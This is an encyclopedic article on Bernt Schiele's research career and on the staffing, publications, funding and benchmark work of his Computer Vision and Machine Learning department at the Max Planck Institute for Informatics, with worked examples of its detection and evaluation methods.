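# Bernt Schiele and the Computer Vision and Machine Learning Department at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics

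## Bernt Schiele's career and early research

Bernt Schiele (born 1968) is a German computer scientist who works on computer vision, the use of programs to extract information from images and video. Since 2010 he has been a director at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken and a professor at Saarland University. He heads the institute's department of Computer Vision and Machine Learning, which he founded under the name Computer Vision and Multimodal Computing. Multimodal computing processes several kinds of data together, such as video, sound and readings from body-worn sensors.

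Two lines of the department's research bear on trustworthy machine learning. One concerns whether a vision model stays accurate when its input is degraded, unfamiliar or deliberately altered, and the other whether a person can find out what the model's output is based on. The computer science bibliography dblp lists papers of both kinds under Schiele's name for 2024. One describes how to convert ordinary deep neural networks into inherently interpretable ones, whose output can be explained from the network's own computation. Another describes how to certify that small changes to an image will not change how a model labels the image's regions.

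Schiele's earlier research dealt with more basic tasks. Identification means picking out a particular known object, while categorisation means assigning a new object to a kind, such as "car". Detection also locates the object in the image. Segmentation marks which pixels belong to it, and pose estimation finds the position of a person's limbs.

### The post of Max Planck director

The Max Planck Society runs almost 90 institutes for basic research, most of them in Germany, and is funded mainly by the German federal and state governments. On its *About us* page, the Society traces its way of working to Adolf von Harnack, the first president of its predecessor. Under the Harnack principle, it builds institutes around leading researchers, who define their own subjects and choose their own staff. Its recruitment page, *Director at Max Planck*, promises directors complete scientific freedom and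 stable long-term funding. When a director retires, the department closes, and a successor generally builds a new one around a different programme.

The Max Planck Society's *Rules of Procedure for the Assignment of Directorship* (1974) set a director's term at seven years and have the Society's administrative council renew it for another seven unless the council sees grounds for an investigation. Outside scientists also assess the quality and originality of each institute's research, normally every three years, according to the Society's *Scientific Advisory Boards*.

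Directors can use this freedom to change subject entirely. In ScienceGuide's *A different kind of excellence* (2018), a scientist named Zychlinsky confirmed that such switches happen, and the article also includes the remark that depending on external grants would make them impossible. The Society has an interest in making the post sound attractive, and institutes also take project grants, which come with funders' priorities. Still, a director with core funding doesn't need a grant committee's approval to move a department from one topic to another, as Schiele's has moved.

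### Karlsruhe, Pittsburgh and Grenoble

Schiele studied computer science at the University of Karlsruhe and at ENSIMAG, an engineering school in Grenoble, where he wrote a master's thesis in robotics. He received the French degree in 1993 and the German one in 1994, according to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Bernt Schiele*. In 1994 he also worked in Alex Waibel's group at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on interfaces that let people communicate with a computer in more than one way. He then returned to Grenoble for a doctorate in computer vision under James L. Crowley, which he completed in 1997.

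Schiele's doctoral work started from a method that Michael Swain and Dana Ballard published in 1991. They described an object by its colour histogram, a count of how many pixels fall into each range of colour, and recognised the object in a new image by finding the stored histogram closest to the image's own. The counts change little when the object turns or is partly hidden, but they change a good deal when the lighting changes. In their 1996 paper *Object Recognition Using Multidimensional Receptive Field Histograms*, Schiele and Crowley used histograms of local shape instead of colour.

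Their program measures local shape with filters, or "receptive fields", which are small grids of weights. It lays a filter over the neighbourhood of each pixel, multiplies the weights by the brightnesses and adds up the products. The sum is large where the neighbourhood contains a certain pattern, such as an edge running in a certain direction. Dividing by the overall strength of the signal in the neighbourhood cancels out a uniform brightening of the scene. With two filters, every pixel yields a pair of numbers, and the program counts the pairs in a table of 32 by 32 cells. The table does not record where in the image a response occurred, so moving the object does not change the table.

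To compare a new histogram H with a stored histogram T, Schiele and Crowley got their best results from a chi-squared distance, summed over all cells:

χ²(H, T) = Σ (H − T)² / T

The division gives more weight to differences in cells that are normally almost empty. A difference of four pixels adds 1.6 to the distance where the stored count is 10, but 0.016 where it is 1,000.

In the main experiment, they took two series of photographs of 31 objects at six sizes, and used one series as the database and the other as the test. The program identified every test image correctly when it measured the strength and direction of the local brightness gradient. Swain and Ballard's comparison measure reached 91.4% on the same histograms. With a less suitable pair of filters, it reached only 26.9%, while chi-squared reached 94.1%. In a further test, they rotated ten objects to eight orientations in the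 image plane and used sizes missing from the database; the best recognition rate was 99.4%.

These experiments tested identification on a small collection of objects. Every test object was already in the database, and the experiments did not include changes of viewpoint around the object. Schiele and Crowley also deliberately used a minimal set of two filters. Linde and Lindeberg, in *Object Recognition Using Composed Receptive Field Histograms of Higher Dimensionality*, later obtained significantly better recognition by combining more measurements, a direction Schiele and Crowley had suggested.

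### Wearable computing in Zurich

Schiele went from Grenoble to the Media Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he was a postdoctoral associate and visiting assistant professor in Alex Pentland's group. His profile at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics dates the end of this post to 2000, while the Max Planck Society's *Prof. Bernt Schiele* and *Curriculum Vitae Prof. Dr. Bernt Schiele*, from the Leopoldina, the German national academy of sciences, date it to 1999. All three list his assistant professorship at ETH Zurich as lasting from 1999 to 2004.

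In Zurich, part of his research moved from cameras to sensors worn on the body. The aim was context-aware computing, in which a device adapts to what its user is doing without being told. In *Multi-Sensor Activity Context Detection for Wearable Computing*, Kern, Schiele and Schmidt wrote that someone writing on a whiteboard is probably in a discussion and should not be disturbed, while someone typing alone may be more open to interruption. A program that could tell the two apart might hold back a phone call during the discussion but let it through to the person typing.

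Kern and colleagues strapped twelve accelerometers to a user, at both ankles, knees, hips, wrists, elbows and shoulders. A laptop in a backpack recorded the readings about 92 times a second. For each sensor channel, the program computed the mean and variance over the latest half second. A naive Bayes classifier then used these values to choose among eight activities, including sitting, climbing stairs, shaking hands and typing. It treated the measurements as independent, multiplied their probabilities under each activity, and picked the activity with the highest product. The probabilities came from histograms of labelled training data, much as in the Grenoble work.

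More sensors improved recognition on average, but placement also mattered. A single sensor on the leg was enough to recognize sitting, standing and walking. For stairs, the ankle was the best single position, and adding an elbow sensor to those on the shoulder and wrist did not help. The rankings are tentative because the data came from one continuous recording of 18.7 minutes. The recording procedure also distorted them, because the user held a handheld computer in the right hand to note the current activity, which made the right arm's readings less informative.

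Schiele continued this work after leaving Zurich. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Activity Spotting & Composite Activities* lists papers from 2010 on recognising longer activities from the shorter ones that make them up.

### The Implicit Shape Model

In 2004 Schiele became a full professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt. His vision research there included the Implicit Shape Model, a detection method that he and Bastian Leibe had first published in 2003. *Robust Object Detection with Interleaved Categorization and Segmentation* (Leibe, Leonardis and Schiele, 2007), which appeared in print in 2008, describes the method in full. Position is central to the model, which detects unfamiliar members of a category, whereas Schiele's thesis had dealt with known objects and discarded all information about position.

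In training, the program first finds interest points, which are places in an image with distinctive structure, such as corners. It cuts out a small patch around each point and groups patches that look alike. The average of each group becomes an entry in a "codebook" of typical local appearances. From 50 side views of cars, Leibe and colleagues extracted 6,413 patches and obtained 863 entries after dropping every group that contained only one patch. The program then searches the training images again for patches that closely match an entry and stores each one's offset from the centre of the car. The shape of a car is implicit in these offsets, so nobody has to specify it. The stored offsets also let the model combine a front leg from one training cow with a rear leg from another, and so recognise a cow in a pose that none of the training images showed.

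In a new image, each patch that matches an entry votes for possible centres of the object. If the patch lies at horizontal position x and size s, and the entry was stored with offset d at size t, the vote goes to

x − d · (s / t)

and likewise for the vertical position. Each patch has a total weight of one. The program divides it equally among the entries that the patch matches, and then divides each share equally among the offsets stored for that entry.

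In an invented example, a car appears at the same size as in training, and positions are measured in pixels from the top left. The program finds two wheels and a piece of roof. The codebook has one entry for wheels, which stores two offsets because a wheel may be to the left or right of the car's centre. The piece of roof matches two entries, one of them wrongly.

| Patch and position | Matching entry | Stored offset from centre | Vote for centre | Weight |
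|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left wheel (100, 80) | Wheel | (−40, +20) | (140, 60) | 0.5 |
| Left wheel (100, 80) | Wheel | (+40, +20) | (60, 60) | 0.5 |
| Right wheel (180, 80) | Wheel | (−40, +20) | (220, 60) | 0.5 |
| Right wheel (180, 80) | Wheel | (+40, +20) | (140, 60) | 0.5 |
| Roof (150, 45) | Roof edge | (+10, −15) | (140, 60) | 0.5 |
| Roof (150, 45) | Bumper | (−50, +10) | (200, 35) | 0.5 |

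The point (140, 60) receives votes totaling 1.5, and no other point receives more than 0.5. Either wheel alone would have left two equally good candidates. If the car had been twice as large as in training, every offset would have doubled. In real images, the votes scatter, so the program searches for the place where they are densest by adding up those within a small window scaled to the object's size.

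Since the score is a sum of votes, the program can trace a detection back to the patches that produced it. The training images included outlines separating object from background, and the program stores a small piece of outline with each offset. It combines these pieces to calculate the probability that each pixel belongs to the object. A final check scores each candidate using only its own pixels and assigns any pixels shared by two overlapping candidates to one of them.

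Leibe and colleagues tested the car detector on 170 images containing 200 cars. Voting alone found 182 of the cars, with 18 false detections. Adding the final check raised the number found to 195 and cut false detections to five, although a competing method by Mutch and Lowe had by then reached 99.9% on the same images. In video frames, the detector found 99.1% of fully visible cows but 69.0% of those that were half hidden. It also depended on viewpoint, and after training on side views of motorbikes it did much worse on a test set where only 39% of the motorbikes appeared from the side.

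One failure is relevant to the later work on interpretability. In rear views of cars, the shadow under the vehicle was an important feature, and a displaced shadow sometimes shifted the detected box. The model was finding the car partly by using something outside it. Tracing votes back to pixels, which is part of the model's calculation, exposes this kind of dependence. However, Leibe and colleagues built the tracing to improve detection and did not test whether it helped people understand the system.

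### Saarbrücken and professional standing

Schiele's group moved into its rooms in Saarbrücken on 1 October 2010, according to the Saarland Informatics Campus' *News Archiv*, and he signed the institute's annual report for 2011 as managing director. His institute profile describes research close to his work in Zurich and Darmstadt: recognising objects and people in three dimensions, understanding traffic scenes, and recognising human activity from sensors, with machine learning as a common theme. The profile does not mention robustness or interpretability. The Leopoldina's CV, which includes an honour from 2022, describes his research in nearly the same terms. Such profiles evidently lag behind the research, so dated publications are a better guide to when it changed.

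Schiele's main honours are also for his work on perception. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) made him a fellow in its class of 2017, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) did so in its class of 2021. The CSAuthors page *Bernt Schiele* gives nearly the same citation for both, "for contributions to large-scale object recognition, human detection, and pose estimation". The ACM's 2021 class had 71 fellows, four of them in Germany, according to Saarland Informatics Campus' *High international honors for three Saarbrücken computer scientists*. Schiele is also a fellow of the International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR) and has been a member of the Leopoldina since 2021. He has been associate editor in chief of *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* and an associate editor of the *International Journal of Computer Vision*.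 He was a programme co-chair of two major conferences, ICCV in 2011 and ECCV in 2014, and a general co-chair of ECCV in 2018.

Schiele and five colleagues from four Saarbrücken institutions won a place in ELLIS, a European network for machine learning research. Their unit opened on 1 September 2020 with Schiele as chairman. ELLIS's *Unit Saarbrücken* commits the unit to algorithms for "high trustworthiness, controllability, and explainability". In the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Saarbrücken becomes part of the European network ELLIS*, Schiele said the researchers wanted to study how artificial intelligence will affect humanity and how to reconcile it with social values. He is now the unit's director and a programme director in the wider network.

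## The department's founding, groups, size and output

Schiele's appointment as a director runs from 2010 to 2035, according to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Sixteenth Biennial Status Report* (2023). He turns 67 in 2035, so the date probably marks his retirement, when the department would normally close. The institute's two-yearly reports include a chapter on each department, and these chapters are the fullest source on how Schiele's department has grown. However, the institute is describing its own work, which it often calls "ground-breaking". The counts of staff and papers are more useful than the praise, though the institute has not always counted them in the same way.

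### Founding and change of name

*Computer Vision and Multimodal Computing* (Schiele, 2010) describes a new department of ten scientists working in two fields. The first was computer vision, where they concentrated on recognising objects and understanding scenes in three dimensions. The second was recognising a person's situation from several kinds of sensor at once, which continued research Schiele had begun in Zurich.

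The department also shared the term "multimodal computing" with the rest of the institute. The institute's *Fourteenth Biennial Status Report* (2019) still described algorithms for multimodal computing as the institute's central research theme. All the institute's directors were principal investigators in a research cluster on the same subject, which the German Research Foundation (DFG) set up in 2007 and funded until 2019.

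The department later changed its name to Computer Vision and Machine Learning. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics explained in 2023 that multimodal computing had become "less of a research focus" over the years, and that machine learning, which had always been part of the department's research, had become much more important, both for its work on vision and in general.

Staff changes support the first reason. In 2019 the department's focus within multimodal computing was perceptual user interfaces, the subject of Andreas Bulling's group, but Bulling had already left for a faculty post in Stuttgart. The end of the cluster's funding may also have made the old name less useful, although the institute did not mention it. Research that combined several kinds of data continued. Zeynep Akata's group, Multimodal Deep Learning, worked on images together with language and kept the older term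 in its name.

The date of the change is less certain. An organisation chart from March 2019 still has the old name. In 2023 the institute placed the renaming in "the last reporting period", which could mean either the two years just ended, March 2021 to March 2023, or the two years before, covered by the institute's *Fifteenth Biennial Scientific Report* (2021). The earlier period is more likely, because the next paragraph of the 2023 chapter calls the current one "the reporting period". If so, the department changed its name between March 2019 and February 2021.

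### Staff

A research group leader runs a group with its own doctoral students inside the department. Some leaders hold their main post elsewhere. In 2019 the institute used the term "associated" for these leaders, who were former senior researchers who had taken outside posts but still supervised doctoral students in Saarbrücken. By 2023 it called such leaders "affiliated" and paid part of the cost of their groups.

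| Staff | Early 2019 | March 2021 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research group leaders | 3 | 3 |
| Associated or affiliated group leaders | 3 | 3 |
| Postdocs | 3 | 6 |
| Doctoral students | 19 | 28 |
| Total, without Schiele | 28 | 40 |

The institute normally counts doctoral students as scientists, so the ten scientists of 2010 probably included some. If so, the department nearly tripled in size in its first nine years and then grew by up to another 43%. The later growth may have been smaller because the 2019 numbers count only the people there at the time of writing, whereas the later numbers count everyone the department was "home to" over two years. They could therefore include both a postdoc who left in 2021 and a successor who arrived in 2022.

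Even so, the department seems to have grown while the institute did not. The institute had 96 doctoral students in both 2019 and 2023, and its total number of scientists fell from 153 to 140. In the later count, 11 of the department's 40 staff were women (27.5%). The institute reported a share of 22% for 2019, but the seven women it listed (one group leader, three postdocs and three doctoral students) would be 25% of a staff of 28.

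Both counts are several years old. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Seventeenth Biennial Scientific Report* (2025) covers April 2023 to April 2025.

### The groups and their leaders

Three of the department's six group leaders in 2019 no longer had groups there by the 2021–2023 period, and three newcomers had taken their places. Most of these leaders are senior researchers, a rank the institute compares to an assistant professor without tenure. The institute expects the great majority to leave for professorships or leading posts in industry, so the department's range of subjects depends partly on who has recently joined or left.

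| Leader | Group | 2019 | 2021–2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario Fritz | Scalable Learning and Perception | Associated | – | – |
| Andreas Bulling | Perceptual User Interfaces | Associated | – | – |
| Bjoern Andres | Combinatorial Image Analysis | Associated | – | – |
| Zeynep Akata | Multimodal Deep Learning | Group leader | Affiliated | – |
| Gerard Pons-Moll | Real Virtual Humans | Group leader | Affiliated | Group head |
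| Paul Swoboda | Combinatorial Computer Vision | Group leader | Group leader | Uncertain |
| Dengxin Dai | Vision for Autonomous Systems | – | Group leader | – |
| Margret Keuper | Robust Visual Learning | – | Affiliated | Group head |
| Jan Eric Lenssen | Geometric Representation Learning | – | Group leader | Group head |
| Jonas Fischer | Explainable Machine Learning | – | – | Group head |

Andres was the first of the 2019 leaders to take a post elsewhere. His group treated several vision tasks as the single mathematical problem of dividing a graph into clusters. To follow people through a video, for instance, a program can make every detection of a person a node and give each link between two nodes a weight that reflects how likely they are to show the same person. It then searches for the division whose cut links have the lowest total weight, and each resulting cluster is one person's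 path. Andres became a group leader at Bosch's centre for artificial intelligence in October 2017 and also accepted an honorary professorship at Tübingen. Swoboda, whom the institute appointed in 2018, continued to treat vision tasks as combinatorial problems of this kind.

Fritz moved in July 2018 to CISPA, a research centre for information security near the institute. His group had trained programs to predict whether objects would remain stable, and used the predictions to guide a robot. He and Schiele also studied the security of machine learning, and showed that an outsider can work out details of a neural network's architecture by observing only its outputs, and can "steal" a model under weak assumptions. The department was therefore interested in trustworthy machine learning before it was renamed.

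Bulling left in November 2018. His group used cameras in phones or on the body to estimate where people were looking, and tried to predict when a phone user's attention would shift. The department has not had a group devoted to human-computer interaction since.

Akata came to the institute on a two-year postdoctoral fellowship for women and became a group leader in 2014. One of her subjects was zero-shot learning, in which a program recognises categories that none of its training images show, using other information such as text about each category. She also built models that explain their decisions in words, and her first paper on these appeared in 2016. She held a post in Amsterdam by 2019 and one in Tübingen by 2023. Pons-Moll, who builds three-dimensional digital models of people and their clothing, joined in 2017. He also moved to Tübingen but still heads a group in the department.

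The newer leaders brought different subjects. Dai worked on computer vision for self-driving cars and other machines in fog, snow and darkness. Keuper, who was at the University of Siegen during 2021–2023, studies how a network's design and training affect its resistance to damaged or deliberately altered images. Lenssen reconstructs three-dimensional objects from one or a few pictures, using regularities such as symmetry. He joined as a postdoc after completing a doctorate in Dortmund in February 2022.

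In 2026 the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Department 2* lists five group heads: Fischer, Keuper, Lenssen, Pons-Moll and Schiele. Two of the five groups now have robustness or explanation in their names. The names are evidence of what the groups' leaders want to be known for, but not of how much of the department's work goes into either subject, because Schiele's own group works on both and much else.

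The same page's list of research areas includes Alexander Koller but not Pons-Moll. Koller is a professor of computational linguistics at Saarland University. In *About me*, he describes himself as associate faculty at the institute, where he has an office. Saarland University's *Research Staff* lists a doctoral student in his university group whom he advises jointly with the institute. He is therefore better understood as a university partner of the department than as the head of a sixth internal group. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Departments*, a directory of the institute's building, has no entry for a Koller group, which supports this reading. It still lists Swoboda's group, but that entry may be out of date, since Swoboda had an offer from the University of Mannheim by 2023.

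### Where doctoral graduates and postdocs went

Nine members of the department completed doctorates in 2017–2019 and eight in 2021–2023. Many went into industry. For the first period, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics named six researchers with offers from companies, among them Google, Amazon and Bosch, and three with postdoctoral offers from universities or research institutes. Companies that made offers in the second period included Meta, Qualcomm and DeepMind. Jiangxin Dong received a faculty offer from Nanjing University of Science and Technology, and Li Jiang one from the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Anna Rohrbach, whose doctoral work won the Max Planck Society's Otto Hahn Medal, first went to Berkeley as a postdoc. By 2023 she was a professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt, where Schiele had taught before moving to Saarbrücken.

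These lists record offers, sometimes more than one per person, and omit anyone who looked for a post and did not find one. The institute's figures for senior researchers are more complete. Of the 76 who had left any of its departments by 2023, 75 had accepted a tenured or tenure-track position at a university or similar research organisation. The institute does not give a separate rate for Schiele's department.

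### Publications

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, which select papers by peer review. The institute puts the acceptance rate of competitive conferences at 10 to 20 per cent. Its reports count the department's papers at a selection of these conferences and in a few journals.

| Where the papers appeared | 2017–2019 | 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected journals | 16 | 17 |
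| Main vision conferences (CVPR, ICCV, ECCV) | 55 | 64 |
| Machine-learning and AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI) | 9 | 19 |
| Human-computer interaction venues (CHI, UIST, IMWUT, ETRA) | 14 | No figure |

The two conference rows with figures for both periods allow the best comparison, because each covers the same conferences throughout. Papers at the machine-learning and AI conferences more than doubled, while papers at the vision conferences rose by 16%. The machine-learning and AI share of the two rows combined rose from 14% to 23%. This supports the institute's second reason for the new name, although the department still published most of its conference papers at vision conferences. The boundary between the fields is loose, since a paper on a new way of training neural networks can appear at either kind of conference.

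The journal figures are harder to compare. For 2017–2019 the institute counted two journals, both on vision and pattern recognition. For 2021–2023 it added one on computer graphics and one on computational linguistics. The total rose from 16 to 17, but the department may have published less in the two original journals. The institute stopped reporting a figure for human-computer interaction after Bulling left, so its absence does not mean that the department published nothing in that field.

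The department's chapters also describe research by affiliated groups alongside that of the groups in Saarbrücken, and the paper counts do not separate the two. A paper from Akata's group in Tübingen could therefore add to the department's total even though the institute paid for only part of that group. Dividing papers by staff would give a misleading measure of productivity, especially since the two staff counts follow different rules.

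None of these figures measures quality. A paper count gives the same weight to papers that other researchers build on and papers they ignore. Two papers on how to test zero-shot learning, by Akata, Schiele and colleagues, together gathered more than 200 citations between June 2017 and early 2019, but each adds only one to the count. Citations are also an imperfect measure, because a paper that provides a test for others to use tends to collect them faster than one that answers a difficult question.

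The institute's account of prizes needs checking before they can serve as another guide. Pose-NDF, a paper on human poses, received an honourable mention for best paper at ECCV 2022 according to one passage of the institute's 2023 report, but won the prize for best student paper there according to another. The department's own summary of awards also lists the honourable mention.

### Outside funding

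The Max Planck Society's core funding pays for the department's basic operation, but several groups and doctoral programmes also depend on outside money. Two group leaders have won places in the DFG's Emmy Noether Programme, which lets early-career scientists qualify for a professorship by leading their own group. Pons-Moll received 1.6 million euros in December 2018. Lenssen will receive about 1.9 million euros over six years for a group called Spatial Modeling and Reasoning (Max Planck Institute for Informatics, 2025). The group will develop compact representations of three-dimensional scenes and models that reason about them, for example by forming hypotheses about parts the camera cannot see. Intended uses include robots and self-driving vehicles.

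The DFG also funds a research training group on "neuroexplicit" models of language, vision and action, which it approved in 2023 and may support for up to nine years. A neuroexplicit model combines a neural network with components that people design explicitly, such as rules or a model of physics. The group aims to keep the network's ability to learn from data while making the system safer, more reliable and easier to interpret. Koller is the group's speaker, and Schiele and Christian Theobalt, who heads the institute's department of Visual Computing and Artificial Intelligence, represent the institute. The other partners include several Saarland University departments and CISPA. Schiele also represents Saarbrücken in ELIZA, a graduate school for artificial intelligence that has seven German partners and is funded by the German Academic Exchange Service.

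From 2021 to 2023, members of the department won a doctoral fellowship from Meta and research awards from Snap and Huawei. Pons-Moll had earlier received a Google research award and a cooperation agreement with Facebook. The largest commitment by a company appears to be the Saarbrücken Research Center for Visual Computing, Interaction and Artificial Intelligence (VIA), which the institute and Google established in 2022. Theobalt directs it, and Schiele is one of its principal investigators. In 2024 the centre added an area, led by Schiele, on vision-language models, which process images and text together.

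Much less is public about the terms of Google's funding than about the DFG grants. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics calls the arrangement a "strategic partnership" and describes the centre's work as basic research in computer graphics, vision and human-machine interaction. Its description does not include the amount, the duration, the rules on ownership of results, or whether Google has a say in choosing projects. Such a say would limit the freedom that a Max Planck director normally has.

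## Datasets, benchmarks and competitions for machine perception

Benchmarks give more direct evidence of how well the department's methods work than counts of staff and papers do. A benchmark is a fixed set of images or videos with human labels and a scoring rule. Research groups run their methods on the same test images, a program compares the output with the labels, and the organisers rank the methods by score. Many organisers keep the test labels secret so that nobody can tune a method to fit them.

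Scoring rules for object detection usually depend on overlap. A detector draws a box around each object it finds. The overlap is the area that this box shares with the true box, divided by the area that the two boxes cover together:

overlap = area(predicted ∩ true) / area(predicted ∪ true)

Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the overlap is 3,000 / 5,000, or 0.6. Detections commonly count as correct if the overlap is above 0.5, so this one does. If the box were 15 pixels off, the overlap would be 2,500 / 5,500, or about 0.45, and the result would count as two errors, a false detection and a missed pedestrian.

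### Pedestrian detection

In *Pedestrian Detection*, Dollár, Wojek and colleagues (2012) tested sixteen detectors on the same data and in the same way, which their developers had not done. The main test set came from about ten hours of video filmed from a car in ordinary Los Angeles traffic. Annotators spent some 400 hours drawing 350,000 boxes to mark about 2,300 pedestrians. The developers supplied nearly all the detectors already trained, so poor tuning by the evaluators could not explain a low score.

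A detector gives each box a confidence score. Accepting boxes with lower scores finds more pedestrians but produces more false alarms. Dollár and colleagues therefore measured the share of pedestrians missed at nine false-alarm rates, from one per hundred images to one per image, and averaged the results.

| Pedestrians in the Los Angeles test videos | Lowest average miss rate |
|---|---|
| At least 80 pixels tall, fully visible | 22% |
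| 30 to 80 pixels tall, fully visible | 77% |
| At least 50 pixels tall, up to 35% hidden | 73% |
| Less than 30 pixels tall | 95% |
| 35% to 80% hidden | 93% |

Pedestrians between 30 and 80 pixels tall matter most for driving. At 55 kilometres an hour, someone who appears 80 pixels tall is 1.5 seconds away, while someone 30 pixels tall is four seconds away. The detectors worked best on the closest pedestrians, when the driver had least time to react. These miss rates are out of date because they come from detectors built before deep neural networks became dominant in the field.

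The study gives some support to the objection that a high benchmark rank can hide failures outside the test set. The best detector on the INRIA dataset, mostly holiday photos with large, sharp figures, had a miss rate of 20% there and 63% on clearly visible pedestrians in the Los Angeles videos. Still, the order of the detectors was fairly stable across six datasets, so ranks carried over better than scores. Small differences in rank meant little, because the six best detectors did not differ significantly.

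Without a shared test, worse errors can go unnoticed. Many developers had tested their detectors on small cropped windows, some with a pedestrian and some without. Two detectors, Shapelet and HikSvm, had learned to use traces that cropping left at the edges of the windows. Researchers discovered this only when they ran the detectors on full images. Even for the other detectors, results on windows were only weakly related to results on full images, and the ranking changed substantially.

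The dataset belongs to the California Institute of Technology, where Piotr Dollár and Pietro Perona worked. Their co-authors Christian Wojek and Schiele worked in Saarbrücken. The three best detectors all built on earlier work by the study's authors, a possible source of bias. As a safeguard, they published the evaluation code and every detector's output.

### Human poses

The department led the work on MPII Human Pose, a benchmark for finding the positions of people's joints. Earlier datasets mostly showed sports or people standing upright. For *2D Human Pose Estimation*, Andriluka, Pishchulin and colleagues (2014) searched YouTube for more than 800 activities from a list that health researchers use to estimate energy expenditure. They chose 24,920 frames from 3,913 videos and labelled 40,522 people, 28,821 for training and 11,701 for testing. They put all frames from the same video in either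 the training set or the test set, so a method could not score well by memorizing a person or room from a training video.

One of the benchmark's measures, PCKh, counts a joint as correct if the prediction lies within half a head's length of the true position. The main analysis used a related measure for whole body parts, which requires both predicted ends of a part to lie within half that part's average length of their true positions. The best method tested got 42.3% of body parts right overall and 72.8% on the 1,000 people in the simplest poses.

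The detailed labels also showed where methods failed. Unusual poses reduced accuracy the most, while limbs pointing towards the camera, which researchers had considered a central difficulty, mattered less than expected. When people faced away, the methods often confused left and right. The standard test avoided some difficulties by giving each method a person's rough position and size and leaving out people standing close together.

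Three of the dataset's four authors worked at the institute, and the fourth, Peter Gehler, worked at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The winning method was also their own. According to *MPII Human Pose dataset*, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics withholds the test labels to prevent tuning. This makes later scores more trustworthy, but deep networks have long since passed 90% on the PCKh accuracy measure, so the dataset no longer separates strong methods well.

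### Street scenes in good and bad weather

Cityscapes is a benchmark for programs that assign every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road, person or car. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues recorded the scenes from a car in 50 cities, mostly in Germany, and described the dataset in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016). It has 5,000 images with fine labels, which took more than an hour and a half per image, and 20,000 with coarse labels, which took less than seven minutes per image. The organisers assigned whole cities to training, validation or testing, and kept the labels of the 1,525 test images secret.

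The benchmark again scores each class by overlap, this time of pixels. It divides the number of pixels correctly given the class by the sum of that number, the false positives and the misses, then averages the result over 19 classes. A program that ignores the image and always gives each position its most common label scores about 10%. Human labels limit how high a score can go. Two people who labelled the same 30 images agreed on 96% of pixels.

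Large objects dominate such a score, because a nearby lorry covers many more pixels than a distant child. Cordts and colleagues therefore added a second measure that gives more weight to the pixels of people and vehicles that appear small in the image. Halving the resolution of perfect labels hardly changed the ordinary score but clearly lowered the new one.

The carmaker Daimler led the Cityscapes project. Mohamed Omran, Rodrigo Benenson and Schiele worked on it in Saarbrücken, and other authors at the technical universities of Darmstadt and Dresden. When *A Survey on Deep Learning-based Architectures for Semantic Segmentation on 2D images* appeared in 2019, Cityscapes had more than 100 entries and was the most popular benchmark of its kind. Researchers still use it, but leading methods now score above 85%, which leaves little room for large gains.

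High scores are also weak evidence of how a model will perform in unfamiliar conditions. *Sequential image processing methods for improving semantic video segmentation algorithms* (2019) warned that models trained on Cityscapes might do badly on motorways, in the countryside or in countries with different architecture, though it reported no test of this. Cordts and colleagues had deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow, which they thought required special methods and datasets. Lighting affected results even within their images. A network scored 4.5 percentage points higher on images from cold days, which were often cloudy, than on the whole test set.

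ACDC, released in 2021, tests models in bad conditions. Christos Sakaridis of ETH Zurich led the work, with Dengxin Dai and Luc Van Gool. The dataset has 4,006 labelled images, split almost equally between fog, night, rain and snow. It uses the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, so researchers can train a model on Cityscapes and measure how much accuracy it loses on ACDC. Different roads and cameras may cause some of the loss, so ACDC pairs each image with one of nearly the same view in good conditions. It remains a common test of whether models can cope with bad weather. It covers only natural changes, and a model that does well in snow may still fail on a deliberately altered image.

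### Recognising unseen categories

Zero-shot learning, one of Akata's subjects, tests a program on categories absent from its training images. In the dataset Animals with Attributes, the program relies instead on a list of 85 attributes for each of 50 animals. Many methods learn a table of weights W that measures how well an image fits a description:

score(x, y) = θ(x)ᵀ W φ(y)

Here θ(x) is a list of numbers describing the image and φ(y) is the attribute list of animal y. The program chooses the animal with the highest score.

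Xian, Schiele and Akata (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, found that many published comparisons broke the basic rule that test categories must be unseen in training. Researchers normally computed the image features θ(x) with a neural network already trained on 1,000 ImageNet categories. According to a longer version of the paper by Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), those categories included six of the ten supposedly unseen animals, such as the leopard and the giant panda, and seven of twelve test categories in another dataset. The network had already learned to tell these categories apart, and every method did better on them than on the others.

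Xian and colleagues chose new test categories outside the 1,000 and reran the methods. The table gives accuracy on unseen animals for five methods. In the last column, the methods could also choose any of the 40 training animals, as they would need to in practice.

| Method | Old test animals | New test animals | New test animals, all 50 possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFZSL | 80.5% | 68.3% | 1.8% |
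| SJE | 76.7% | 65.6% | 11.3% |
| ALE | 78.6% | 59.9% | 16.8% |
| SYNC | 72.2% | 54.0% | 8.9% |
| SAE | 80.6% | 53.0% | 1.8% |

On a dataset of birds, where only one of 50 test species had overlapped with ImageNet, most methods' scores barely changed, which is consistent with the leak having inflated the earlier animal scores. Part of the fall may also be because the new animals are harder to recognise. The correction also changed the ranking, with SYNC falling from second place to seventh across the datasets.

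The last column shows a different weakness. GFZSL ranked first on both the old and the new splits, but nearly always chose a familiar animal when familiar animals were among the options. Xian and colleagues therefore combined accuracy on familiar categories (a) and unseen ones (b) into a single score, 2ab / (a + b), which is low if either is low. ALE scored 27.5%, with 76.1% accuracy on familiar animals and 16.8% on unseen ones.

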